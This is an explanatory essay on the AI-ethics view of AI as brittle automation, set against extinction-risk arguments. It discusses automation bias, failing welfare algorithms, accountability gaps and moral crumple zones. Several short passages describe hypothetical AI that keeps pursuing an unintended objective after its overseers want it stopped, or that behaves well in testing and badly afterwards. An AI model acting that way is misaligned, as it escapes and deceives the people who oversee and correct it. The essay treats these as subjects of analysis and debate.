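# AI as Brittle Automation: The AI Ethics Alternative to Superintelligence Risk

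## What the critics propose in place of extinction risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) ethics studies what automated systems do to the people who use them or live under their decisions. Several of its best-known scholars trace the harm to institutions that install unreliable automated systems, to staff and citizens who defer to the output, and to companies that escape blame when the output is wrong. They reject the idea that the main danger of AI is a machine more capable than people. "Brittle-automation framing" is a descriptive label for this view, whose holders have no common name for themselves. They disagree on a good deal, but most also object to the industry's effects on labour, the environment and the distribution of power.

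The critics' opponents worry that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause catastrophe or extinction, even without malice or consciousness. If developers train a system towards an objective that differs from what they wanted, and it plans better than its overseers, it could keep pursuing that objective after they want it to stop. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, as placing the risk in AI's "competence" rather than its feelings. Engineers normally fix a product after it fails, but the first failure of a sufficiently capable system might leave nobody able to fix it. So the signers of FLI's open letter of March 2023, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), wanted laboratories to build powerful systems only once they were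 confident that the risks would be manageable. That May, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto (Goudarzi, 2023).

### Language models, capability and reliability

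Much of the quarrel concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define a language model as a system trained to estimate how likely a token (a character, word or string) is, given the text around it. Older models used five words of context or fewer, while newer ones use far more. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had been trained on 570 gigabytes of text. To write an answer, the model repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text. Companies usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. An AI agent uses such a model to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending email.

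Capability means what a system can do at its best or on a typical attempt. Reliability means how consistently it does the task across repeated attempts, varied inputs and real conditions. The two can differ greatly. If a system solves a type of problem half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, while the chance of ten successes is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. A mathematician who can check every answer needs only one success, but a welfare office that posts every letter the system drafts needs all ten to be right. People who fear superintelligence tend to focus on cases like the mathematician's, while the critics tend to focus on cases like the welfare office's.

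A system is brittle if it performs a task well but fails when the task changes in a small or ordinary way. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow automated output and discount the evidence against it, which can lead from a software error to someone's arrest or lost benefit.

### From the parrot paper to *The AI Con*

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Its joint first authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist. Margaret Mitchell, who had headed ethical-AI research at Google, is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The problems the paper described included energy use, training text that over-represents dominant groups, and research effort spent on improving leaderboard scores, none of which had to do with models becoming too clever.

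The lasting part of Bender and colleagues' argument is about meaning. Readers automatically make sense of a sentence by working out what its writer was trying to convey, even when the writer is a stranger. A language model, on their account, has learned only the forms of language and combines them by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers therefore see an intention that isn't there, and text circulates with nobody accountable for its truth. In one of their cases, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, machine translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A reader who didn't know Arabic could not have spotted the mistake from the Hebrew. The parrot description dates from the time of GPT-3, and newer models would have to be tested to see whether it still fits.

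Two years later FLI cited this paper in its open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The paper's listed authors objected to the letter in a reply published on 31 March 2023 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces their list of those harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They accepted some of the letter's proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them in favour of watermarks for synthetic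 media, which they had suggested in 2021, though they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the idea.

The critics and FLI disagree about whether to focus on present or future harms, but their deeper disagreement is about who acts. FLI's letter warned of "powerful digital minds" that might slip out of control. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors saw no such minds. They attributed the race towards larger models to firms, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They therefore wanted rules to bind whoever builds and deploys a system, and asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

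Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the case to general readers later in 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They opened with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They also objected to the evidence behind fears of extinction. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but had not disclosed the data, so outsiders could not check the claim. Bender and Hanna argued that people worried about extinction cited corporate reports of this kind and so based their fears on junk science. This was a fair objection to that evidence in 2023, but it doesn't apply where outsiders can give a model a new problem and check the answer themselves.

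Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* criticised the label "AI" itself. Bender told GeekWire that she does not think "AI" is a thing, but that she does not oppose all automation. In her view, a pattern-recognition tool may be useful, depending on what it automates, whose labour went into it and whether the tests resembled the real task. Generative systems failed her test. The closest to an acceptable use was dialogue for video-game characters, and even there she worried about bigoted output. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Hanna argued that the technology would mostly make jobs worse rather than eliminate them, because employees end up supervising the software, or lose their jobs and return as gig workers.

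The critics' fullest statement is Bender's (2026) encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, which declines to define the term because, she argues, it has never picked out a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal written with three colleagues. She reads even that first use as marketing, saying they needed one name for unrelated projects and some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. She argues that protein-folding software, chess programs, face matching and chatbots are separate systems, and that selling them under one name suggests a single thing that learns flexibly. This argument is persuasive for protein folding and chess, but less so for language models taken alone, since one model can both summarise documents and answer questions, as she and her co-authors had noted in 2021.

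Chatbots stand out among the technologies sold as AI because they seem to understand their users, which Bender calls a parlour trick. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. He expected that anyone who saw the rules would lose the illusion of being understood, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Bender holds that today's models are far more complex but still only manipulate linguistic form, and that salespeople use the illusion of understanding to make quite different products seem credible.

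Bender also describes "AI" as a way to shift accountability. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, with the stated aim of avoiding corruption. Bender writes that these decisions are either purely mechanical or, far more likely, require judgement, in which case elected officials are shirking their job.

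### Extinction warnings as advertising

The critics count extinction warnings as capability hype, or talk that makes AI seem more powerful than it is, because a product that could end the world would have to work. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who issue such warnings are declaring their own work supremely important and worth unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made the same argument in a business magazine three weeks later, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

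Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already given something similar the name "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. The critic keeps a start-up's picture of extraordinary change but replaces the benefits with dangers. His definition, in the blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, covers journalists and grant-funded academics as well as fringe writers. Vice has since applied the word to talk of AI killing everyone.

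The usual reply to these critics is that many people who warn of extinction have no product to sell. This answers the sales-pitch charge but not the criti-hype charge, which is a separate accusation. Hinton signed the extinction statement as a retired professor. Jacob Coxon, whose televised warnings Marcus (2026) discusses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, had left both OpenAI and Anthropic. FLI's letter asked companies to stop work, which would be an unusual way to promote that work, although a skeptic could point out that FLI's largest listed donor in 2021 was the foundation of Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI.

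The best evidence on motives comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote to early signers of the pause letter for a course at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Some wanted to make it easier for developers to justify caution, and others wanted to alert regulators. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage, much like the concerns Bender and Gebru's group had raised in criticizing them. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was tiny and had heavy selection bias. They also studied only the pause letter, not the extinction statement that Altman and Hassabis signed while running companies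 that sell AI. Still, their interviews make it hard to argue that the early signers were trying to market AI. The interviews also lend some support to the critics' complaint, since the letter's most alarming passages drew attention away from worries that its signers held more firmly.

The charge of criti-hype can still apply to people with no financial stake, because they can sincerely repeat an inflated claim. A professor, for example, may have believed a press release. Whether he was wrong to believe it depends on what the systems can do, which can't be determined from anyone's income.

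The argument from motive has another weakness, which shows in Gebru's own version. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview of 5 November 2026, she tied the companies' apocalyptic talk to the coming stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defence contracts they wanted. She also said they were using the talk as an excuse not to list. If the same talk serves both purposes, neither listing nor staying private could count against the theory. Anthropic went public two weeks after the interview, as KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reported.

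Some writers hostile to the industry reject the charge of hype. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urges readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, describe the habit of calling AI hype as "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening. Marcus, an AI researcher, dismisses extinction by 2030 and thinks the constant talk of it has made matters worse, but he considers many other risks real.

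### Who holds which version

Bender and Hanna take the strongest version of this position, arguing that nothing should be called AI and that language models understand nothing. Bender's practical demands had barely changed by late 2026. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, she told KIRO 7 that the new capital could be used to buy influence over officials and steer regulation towards hypothetical dangers. She wanted regulators to address harms in labour, education, healthcare and the environment, and to hear from people who live near data centres and workers replaced by machines.

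Gebru agrees with most of this, but her main concern is power. "Magical machine gods don't exist," she told Duran, and she hears a coded message in the warnings that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he did not regard climate change as the existential risk, he answered that it would not kill every human and that AI could. She objects partly to the ideas behind such answers. With Émile Torres, she has traced the pursuit of human-level general AI to a family of movements with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

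The computer scientist Deborah Raji makes a narrower argument that doesn't depend on a theory of meaning, anyone's motives, or whether superintelligence is near. In a 2022 paper that Bender summarises, Raji and colleagues found that most work on AI, including work on ethics and regulation, relies on the "functionality assumption" that deployed systems work as claimed. They tested this assumption against a database of documented failures. Some systems had been given impossible tasks. Others were badly built, lacked safety features, or failed in ordinary use or under attack. Sellers made these problems worse by misstating what the products could do.

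Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are further from Bender and Hanna's position than their reputation as critics of AI hype suggests. Fortune (2023) reported that they objected to the pause letter because they thought it dwelt on speculative threats and offered nothing against careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data. But they regard AI as a real category, defined partly by whether a system's behaviour emerged from examples instead of explicit code. Ali Alkhatib, whom Bender cites with approval, objects that this definition focuses on engineering and misses AI's purpose, which he takes to be shifting authority from individuals to centralised power. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, as a general and powerful technology that transforms society slowly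 because institutions take decades to adapt. That position allows for large gains in capability, a possibility Bender and Hanna deny. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with FLI about how fast such gains would turn into power over the world, and whether people could keep control of it.

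## How unreliable systems cause harm, and what the argument predicts

The critics give much the same account of how a faulty product harms people, whatever their views on language models. A vendor overstates what its system can do. An institution buys it, usually to save money or to remove human bias from a decision, and cuts the staff or the discretion once used to handle each case. The system then repeats its mistakes in every case of the same kind. Employees who could correct them defer to the output, and the people harmed can't find anyone accountable for it.

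*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Idaho set out in 2011 to build a formula for setting limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients' allowances dropped suddenly. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the figures, the state said its method was a trade secret, and only a class action revealed it. Recipients could appeal, but the reviewers looked at the formula's result and said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question it.

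Idaho built its own formula, so the trouble there didn't start with a sales pitch. Buyers can be enthusiastic about AI without a vendor persuading them. Analysts at the London think tank Chatham House noted in April 2023 that a number of national AI strategies aimed to spread the technology rather than to find out where it worked, and that one proposed writing AI into the specifications of other publicly funded investments. Once an institution has committed to a system, it may be reluctant to acknowledge errors. Raji and colleagues cite an Indiana governor who kept a welfare system running under a $1.4 billion contract while denials of applications rose by 54 per cent.

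Critics have long objected to removing human judgement. Bender quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, who wrote in 1976 that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions only in the sense that they can flip coins in a sophisticated way. A faulty formula can harm far more people than a careless caseworker, because it can be applied to everyone in the state at once. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. But a formula is also easier to fix, since one correction changes every later case.

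This argument explains harm from products that don't work, which is only part of what the critics object to. David Karpf, who studies digital politics, described two kinds of harmful technology in a newsletter soon after the pause letter of March 2023. Some technologies work as advertised and cause trouble because so many people have them, as when stalkers slip Apple's AirTags, sold for finding lost keys, into women's bags. Others don't work, but institutions build them into their routines anyway. Karpf thought the letter's signers were worrying about the first kind when they should have worried about the second. He wanted a slowdown too, but to learn the technology's limits. The harms that Bender and Hanna listed in Scientific American that year include both kinds, such as wrongful arrests, which usually involve a software error, and deepfake pornography, which does harm by being convincing.

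### How products fail to work

Raji and colleagues blame much of this harm on the functionality assumption, the belief that deployed systems work as claimed. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found few acknowledging that AI might not work as advertised. Auditors of hiring software check that it selects members of protected groups at no less than four-fifths of the rate for others, but they rarely check whether it picks people who can do the job.

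They put the fear of runaway AI on the same list and called it extremely premature. In their view, it presumes the industry can already make a system carry out any clearly stated goal, leaving the choice of goal as the main problem. Some people do fear that a system will pursue a badly chosen goal too well. Others fear that developers will choose a sensible goal but fail to instil it in a system capable enough for the failure to matter, and that fear doesn't presume a competent industry.

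To challenge the assumption, Raji and colleagues took a crowdsourced database of over 800 AI controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted these by cause until the categories stopped changing, then chose well-documented cases to illustrate each one. The resulting catalogue describes ways products fail, but it can't give a failure rate because the database doesn't include systems that worked. The cases also all predate ChatGPT.

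Some products attempt tasks that are impossible, either because the task makes no sense or because the necessary data doesn't exist. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University made a claim of the first kind when they announced that they could predict criminality from a picture of someone's face. Software that predicts where crimes will happen has the second problem. It would need accurate records of where crimes have happened, but police records partly reflect where officers patrolled and which victims came forward.

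Engineering failures come from developers' choices. A design can favour the wrong kind of error. After a BBC investigation in 2014 exposed cheating on English tests in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else, and classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results, and experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. A team can also carry out a reasonable design badly. Idaho's team had to throw away two-thirds of its records because of data errors, and built the formula on the rest. Or a product may lack a safeguard against a foreseeable mistake. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could silence with a wave, because the sensor could respond to unintended waves.

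Other systems fail only in use, sometimes because of ordinary variation in wording. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, its search engine, which used a language model, returned a list of things not to do. An adversary can cause a failure deliberately, such as by wearing a 3D-printed mask to fool a face-detection system. Users can also cause failures by accident, as when Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches on "non-suitable" images, which raised the odds of a false match.

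Raji and colleagues' remaining group covers what sellers tell buyers. ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed to have AI that could replace a small firm's accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and some customers received financial records full of errors. A seller can also promote a real product for a job it can't reliably do. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at its default setting, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. But it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent and put the advice in manuals that customers didn't read.

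Better technology would help with some of these failures more than others. More robust models would misread fewer searches and bad photographs, but no model could infer a criminal tendency from a face, and a vendor with an excellent product can still exaggerate. IBM's Watson for cancer care suffered from both fragmented medical records and inflated marketing, and the MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its Watson project after spending $62 million.

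### An invented fraud detector

The effect of scale is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000,000 people claim a benefit, that 1 per cent of the claims are fraudulent, and that the agency buys a system that is right 95 per cent of the time on both fraudulent and honest claims. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 frauds. It also flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 49,500 people. Of the 59,000 people it flags, 84 per cent are therefore honest, although the vendor can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. (A system that never flagged anyone would be right 99 per cent of the time.)

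Staff then review the flags. If they overturn a fifth of the false ones, the agency penalises 39,600 honest people:

1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 39,600

The four numbers are the claims processed, the share that are honest, the error rate on honest claims, and the share of false flags that staff let through. If accuracy on honest claims rises to 99.9 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, false flags fall to 990 and the agency penalises 792 honest people. To get the same result at the original accuracy, staff would have to overturn 98.4 per cent of false flags.

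Better systems can greatly reduce this harm, and the critics' account allows for that. But wider use could undo the gain. If the improved system's reputation led governments to run it on fifty times as many claims, they would again penalise 39,600 honest people. Greater deference to the system would have a much smaller effect, because even if every false flag were missed, there would be only 990 in each million claims.

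The example also leaves out how many errors were made before the system was introduced. Karpf's minimum moral standard for an automated system is that it makes fewer errors than whatever it replaces, so 39,600 wrongful penalties would be an improvement if caseworkers used to impose 60,000. Chatham House's analysts thought that the efficiency gained from a fraud detector was in no way comparable to the harm of a wrongful accusation, and that weighing one against the other was misleading. But an agency has to check claims somehow, and human investigators accuse innocent people too.

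### Why nobody has to answer

All 49,500 false flags in the example fall within the vendor's specification, so the vendor can say that the system performed as promised. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried about such excuses in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, examines how machine learning affects those barriers. On her account, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. The barriers make it harder to establish who caused a harm and who was at fault, and harder to get anyone to answer for it.

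The problem of "many hands" makes it hard to tell who caused the harm. Several teams write a piece of software, no one person controls every decision, and the product depends on other firms' code and on hardware that may itself be faulty. Machine learning adds the people who collect data, define the task and choose a model, which many people at another company may have helped train.

Calling software errors "bugs" obscures fault, because it implies that they are a natural hazard of programming and that nobody did wrong. This excuse is more plausible for statistical systems. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can call the miss an expected error. If its accuracy in the clinic is much lower than 94 per cent, they can call that a bug, even if the cause was negligence.

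People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. The remaining barrier she describes is ownership without liability. Companies keep strong property rights in their software while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does, and they cite trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out.

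Cooper and colleagues don't regard the barriers as permanent. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory results as a defect and tried to fix it, when they could have dismissed them as inherent to machine learning. The blogger Andy Masley goes further in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, arguing that software is easier to hold to account than people are. He says problems with a big company's product are easier to identify, the company is easier to pressure, and the program is easier to change. That is plausible for ChatGPT, which has a huge number of users and a famous owner. But Idaho's Medicaid recipients had to sue before they could see the formula. Once they had it, they could point to its flaws, which is harder to do with a caseworker's private prejudice.

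When somebody does take the blame, it is often the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the automated system by placing responsibility for its failure on a human operator who had limited control over it.

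One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mostly monitor the systems. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. As the stall deepened, the angle of attack became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

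News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors iced up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it gave a human the specified time to take over, which left the pilots as the only component that could have failed.

Elish thought self-driving cars would probably create more moral crumple zones, and discussed a recent crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a person, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, while prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup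 driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Police believed she had been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely required intervention and to react instantly when it did.

Nissenbaum expected people to blame the computer, and Elish found them blaming the operator. If both outcomes fit the argument, it is testable only if some other outcome would count against it, and Elish describes one. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, and numerous lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the fault came to light slowly and they couldn't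 have seen it. So companies often, but not always, avoid answering for their systems.

### Six predictions

The critics seldom state their claims as testable predictions, but their dated statements imply at least six. People who fear superintelligence can accept several of these, and their own argument relies on the one about human checkers.

1. Harm tracks deployment and deference more than capability. The DAIR statement of March 2023 implies as much, and Karpf wrote soon afterwards that the biggest threat from generative AI was its use in systems for which it was badly suited. The fraud example can't establish this, because the error rate multiplies the total just as the number of claims does. The critics need a further claim about institutions, for instance that they expand their use of a system whenever it improves. Total harm that fell steadily as systems got better would count against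 them. So would serious damage by a highly capable system that nobody had deferred to. The superintelligence-risk framing can accept this prediction for today's welfare and policing software, but not for systems that could escape their operators' control.

2. Failures in use persist after test scores rise. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that machine-learning products generally do much worse on the data they meet in practice than on the simple tests that sellers advertise. Chatham House's analysts called such failures endemic in 2023, though they thought it undeniable that AI would someday succeed where it was then struggling. Karpf had just asked Google's Bard chatbot to summarise a book he had written, and Bard invented a different book with the same title and another author. A single error from 2023 reveals little about later models, since the prediction concerns a trend. If errors in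 ordinary use fell as fast as errors on tests, it would be wrong. People who fear superintelligence accept it, because they worry about models that behave well in testing and badly afterwards.

3. Human checkers miss many errors. Elish argued in 2019 that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, and cited decades of research in which operators' skills and awareness faded as automation took over. She also granted that automation had made flying significantly safer, so a pilot who misses some errors may still be safer with an autopilot than without one. Controlled trials could refute the prediction if people who saw a machine's answer caught its mistakes about as often as people who worked without it. The superintelligence-risk framing depends on something similar. If reviewers can't catch the mistakes in a benefits formula, they are unlikely to catch those of a system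 that plans better than they do.

4. Automation degrades work more than it replaces it. Bender's example, from January 2026, is translators, who found their commissions drying up after ChatGPT appeared and received offers to correct machine translations instead. The new work paid less and wasn't correspondingly easier. Hanna had made the general argument in 2025. A translator who loses a job and returns as a gig worker could count as either degraded or replaced, so a fair test would look at hours of paid work as well as pay and conditions. A large, lasting fall in hours would count against the critics. Someone who expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything can accept the prediction for now, but would expect replacement in the end.

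5. Extinction talk draws attention from present harms. The Stochastic Parrots authors made this complaint in the March 2023 reply that Fox Business quoted, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues made a similar one in the Journal of Medical Ethics. According to UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they thought such talk also distracted people from AI's benefits, which is not a worry that Bender often voices. The prediction would fail if news coverage and legislation on present harms grew alongside the warnings. People who issue the warnings mostly reject it. They could also accept it and still think the diversion worthwhile, because attention to a real risk of extinction would be well spent.

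6. Language models do not lead to superintelligence. Only the stronger version of the framing includes this. Karpf denied in 2023 that artificial general intelligence was close. Bender wrote in January 2026 that no technology sold as AI lives up to the claims made for it or soon will, and UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports her view that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. The prediction would be wrong if systems built on language models came to outperform experts at most intellectual work, including the work of improving such systems. A critic could reply that they still understood nothing, but then no performance could count against the claim, and the claim would offer no reassurance about what the systems might do. Most people who expect superintelligence soon reject this prediction. Others could accept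 it and expect the danger to come from a different design.

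## Whether AI can be both incapable and dangerous

Some critics call AI useless and also warn that it will wreck jobs, truth and democracy. Their opponents say these claims contradict each other and that the critics must give one up. They argue that if a chatbot is only an autocomplete program that produces falsehoods, employers have no reason to replace workers with it and voters have no reason to listen to it. A chatbot that does threaten jobs and elections, in their view, must be good at something.

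In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton started a public quarrel with a version of this argument in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that outside critics mostly believe AI "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study it believe it is "real and dangerous". He sided with the insiders. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users as evidence that AI was real. As evidence of danger, he quoted Amazon's security chief, who said that attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. The count alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from generative AI. Newton thought the skeptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling. He called their view a comfort because people who expect a product to collapse don't prepare for it to succeed.

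Newton's main example of a skeptic was Gary Marcus, who denied holding that position in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Marcus thought language models were overrated, but he expected human-level AI to arrive eventually by other means, and he wanted governments to start on a treaty now in case he was wrong about the timing. He also accused Newton of assuming that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. He replied that a model that can't tell fact from falsehood can write propaganda, and that an army could choose targets with one that hallucinates.

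David Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that generative AI is dangerous "specifically because it does not work as-advertised". He compared it to ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 the New York Times asked whether the sensors invaded people's privacy, and took for granted that they could find gunfire. In 2024 it reported an audit that found the system was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf wrote that if ShotSpotter had failed only in a laboratory, the failure would have been a problem for the company and its investors, but it became everyone's problem when governments bought the product.

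Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, objected to treating AI skeptics as a single camp. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* he sorted them into eight groups, with Marcus in a group of his own, and asked whether each group thought AI was fake or that it sucked. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for one, which he called the neo-Luddite wing. He put Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru among those who see AI's power as significant and dangerous. That fits Gebru better than Bender, whose book with Alex Hanna the next year described artificial intelligence as "a con". Riley's list shows that Newton's objection doesn't apply to most skeptics, but it still applies to those who call AI fake.

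Dan Kagan-Kans renewed the objection with those people in mind in February 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that bosses are firing productive workers "and replacing them with janky AI", and Bender and Hanna, who say that AI won't replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier". He called this picture "practically Cubist", since it has managers filling jobs with something that isn't real and can't do the work. He compared the autocomplete argument to the familiar point that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the molecule absorbs radiation. Some progressives agreed with him, including Bracy, who told her own side to "get our story straight" in *The Critics are Right*.

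Andy Masley had already separated two claims that people in this debate tend to conflate, that AI is bad and that AI is useless. In *AI can be bad without being useless* (2025), he described a commenter who couldn't see how he could wish TikTok didn't exist and still call it useful to its users. Masley answered that he would also prefer a world without nuclear weapons, which are extremely useful to the countries that have them. His distinction helps critics who say that chatbots work and do harm, but those who say that chatbots don't work need Karpf's argument instead.

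### What "incapable" means, and how harm happens

People who call AI incapable may mean that it can't do a task at all, that it does the task unreliably, or that it does the task without understanding anything. Software meant to detect criminality in a face can't do its task at all. Marcus was describing unreliability when he told Newton that newer models often get his published test questions right but "miss slight variations". Bender mainly argues that AI doesn't understand anything. She holds this "in principle", so, as Kagan-Kans points out, no improvement in the models could change her verdict.

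Harm can also happen in different ways. People may rely on wrong output, a system may do what a malicious user wants, or making and running the system may cause harm whatever it produces. In his reply to Kagan-Kans, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Brian Merchant relied partly on harms of this last kind, such as data centres' energy use and the training of models on artists' work without consent.

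The table shows which combinations a critic can consistently assert.

| | People rely on bad output | A harmful user gets what they want | Making and running it has costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It can't do the task** | Consistent, if people believe it works | Contradictory, if the harm depends on that task | Consistent |
| **It does the task unreliably** | Consistent | Consistent, if the user can afford the failures | Consistent |
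| **It does the task without understanding** | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

Critics contradict themselves if they say that a system can't do a task and also that a malicious user will succeed by having it do that task. But the task a vendor advertises may differ from what the buyer wants. An official who wants to cut spending may be happy with a fraud detector that can't detect fraud, as long as it rejects many claims.

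Whether an unreliable system is useful to someone who wants to do harm depends on how much each failure sets them back. Whoever was behind the attacks on Amazon could ignore the millions that failed, but a kidnapper who imitates a relative's voice on the phone may get only one chance. People who rely on a system's output would soon abandon it if it were always wrong. Being right most of the time can make it more harmful, because they may stop checking it.

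A critic who thinks AI is useless seems safest objecting to the resources used to make and run it, since a data centre draws power whether or not the answers are correct. But this resource use grows with demand, so a critic who expects it to keep growing has to explain why people go on paying for something useless. A con could explain investors' money for some years, but it explains less well why hundreds of millions of ordinary people keep using AI.

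AI could also do harm by escaping human control, which would require a great deal of competence. Critics who deny that AI has this competence also deny this danger, so their position is consistent, though it may be mistaken.

### Replacing staff with something worse

Kelly Hayes opened a podcast with Merchant, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, by asking how a technology could change the world so much without having to work "particularly well". Doctorow's account of job loss is one answer. In a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that a boss will fire you, keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. In his example, a hospital chain fires nine out of ten radiologists, saves $20 million a year in pay, gives the vendor $10 million, and leaves the remaining radiologists to check the machine's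 diagnoses.

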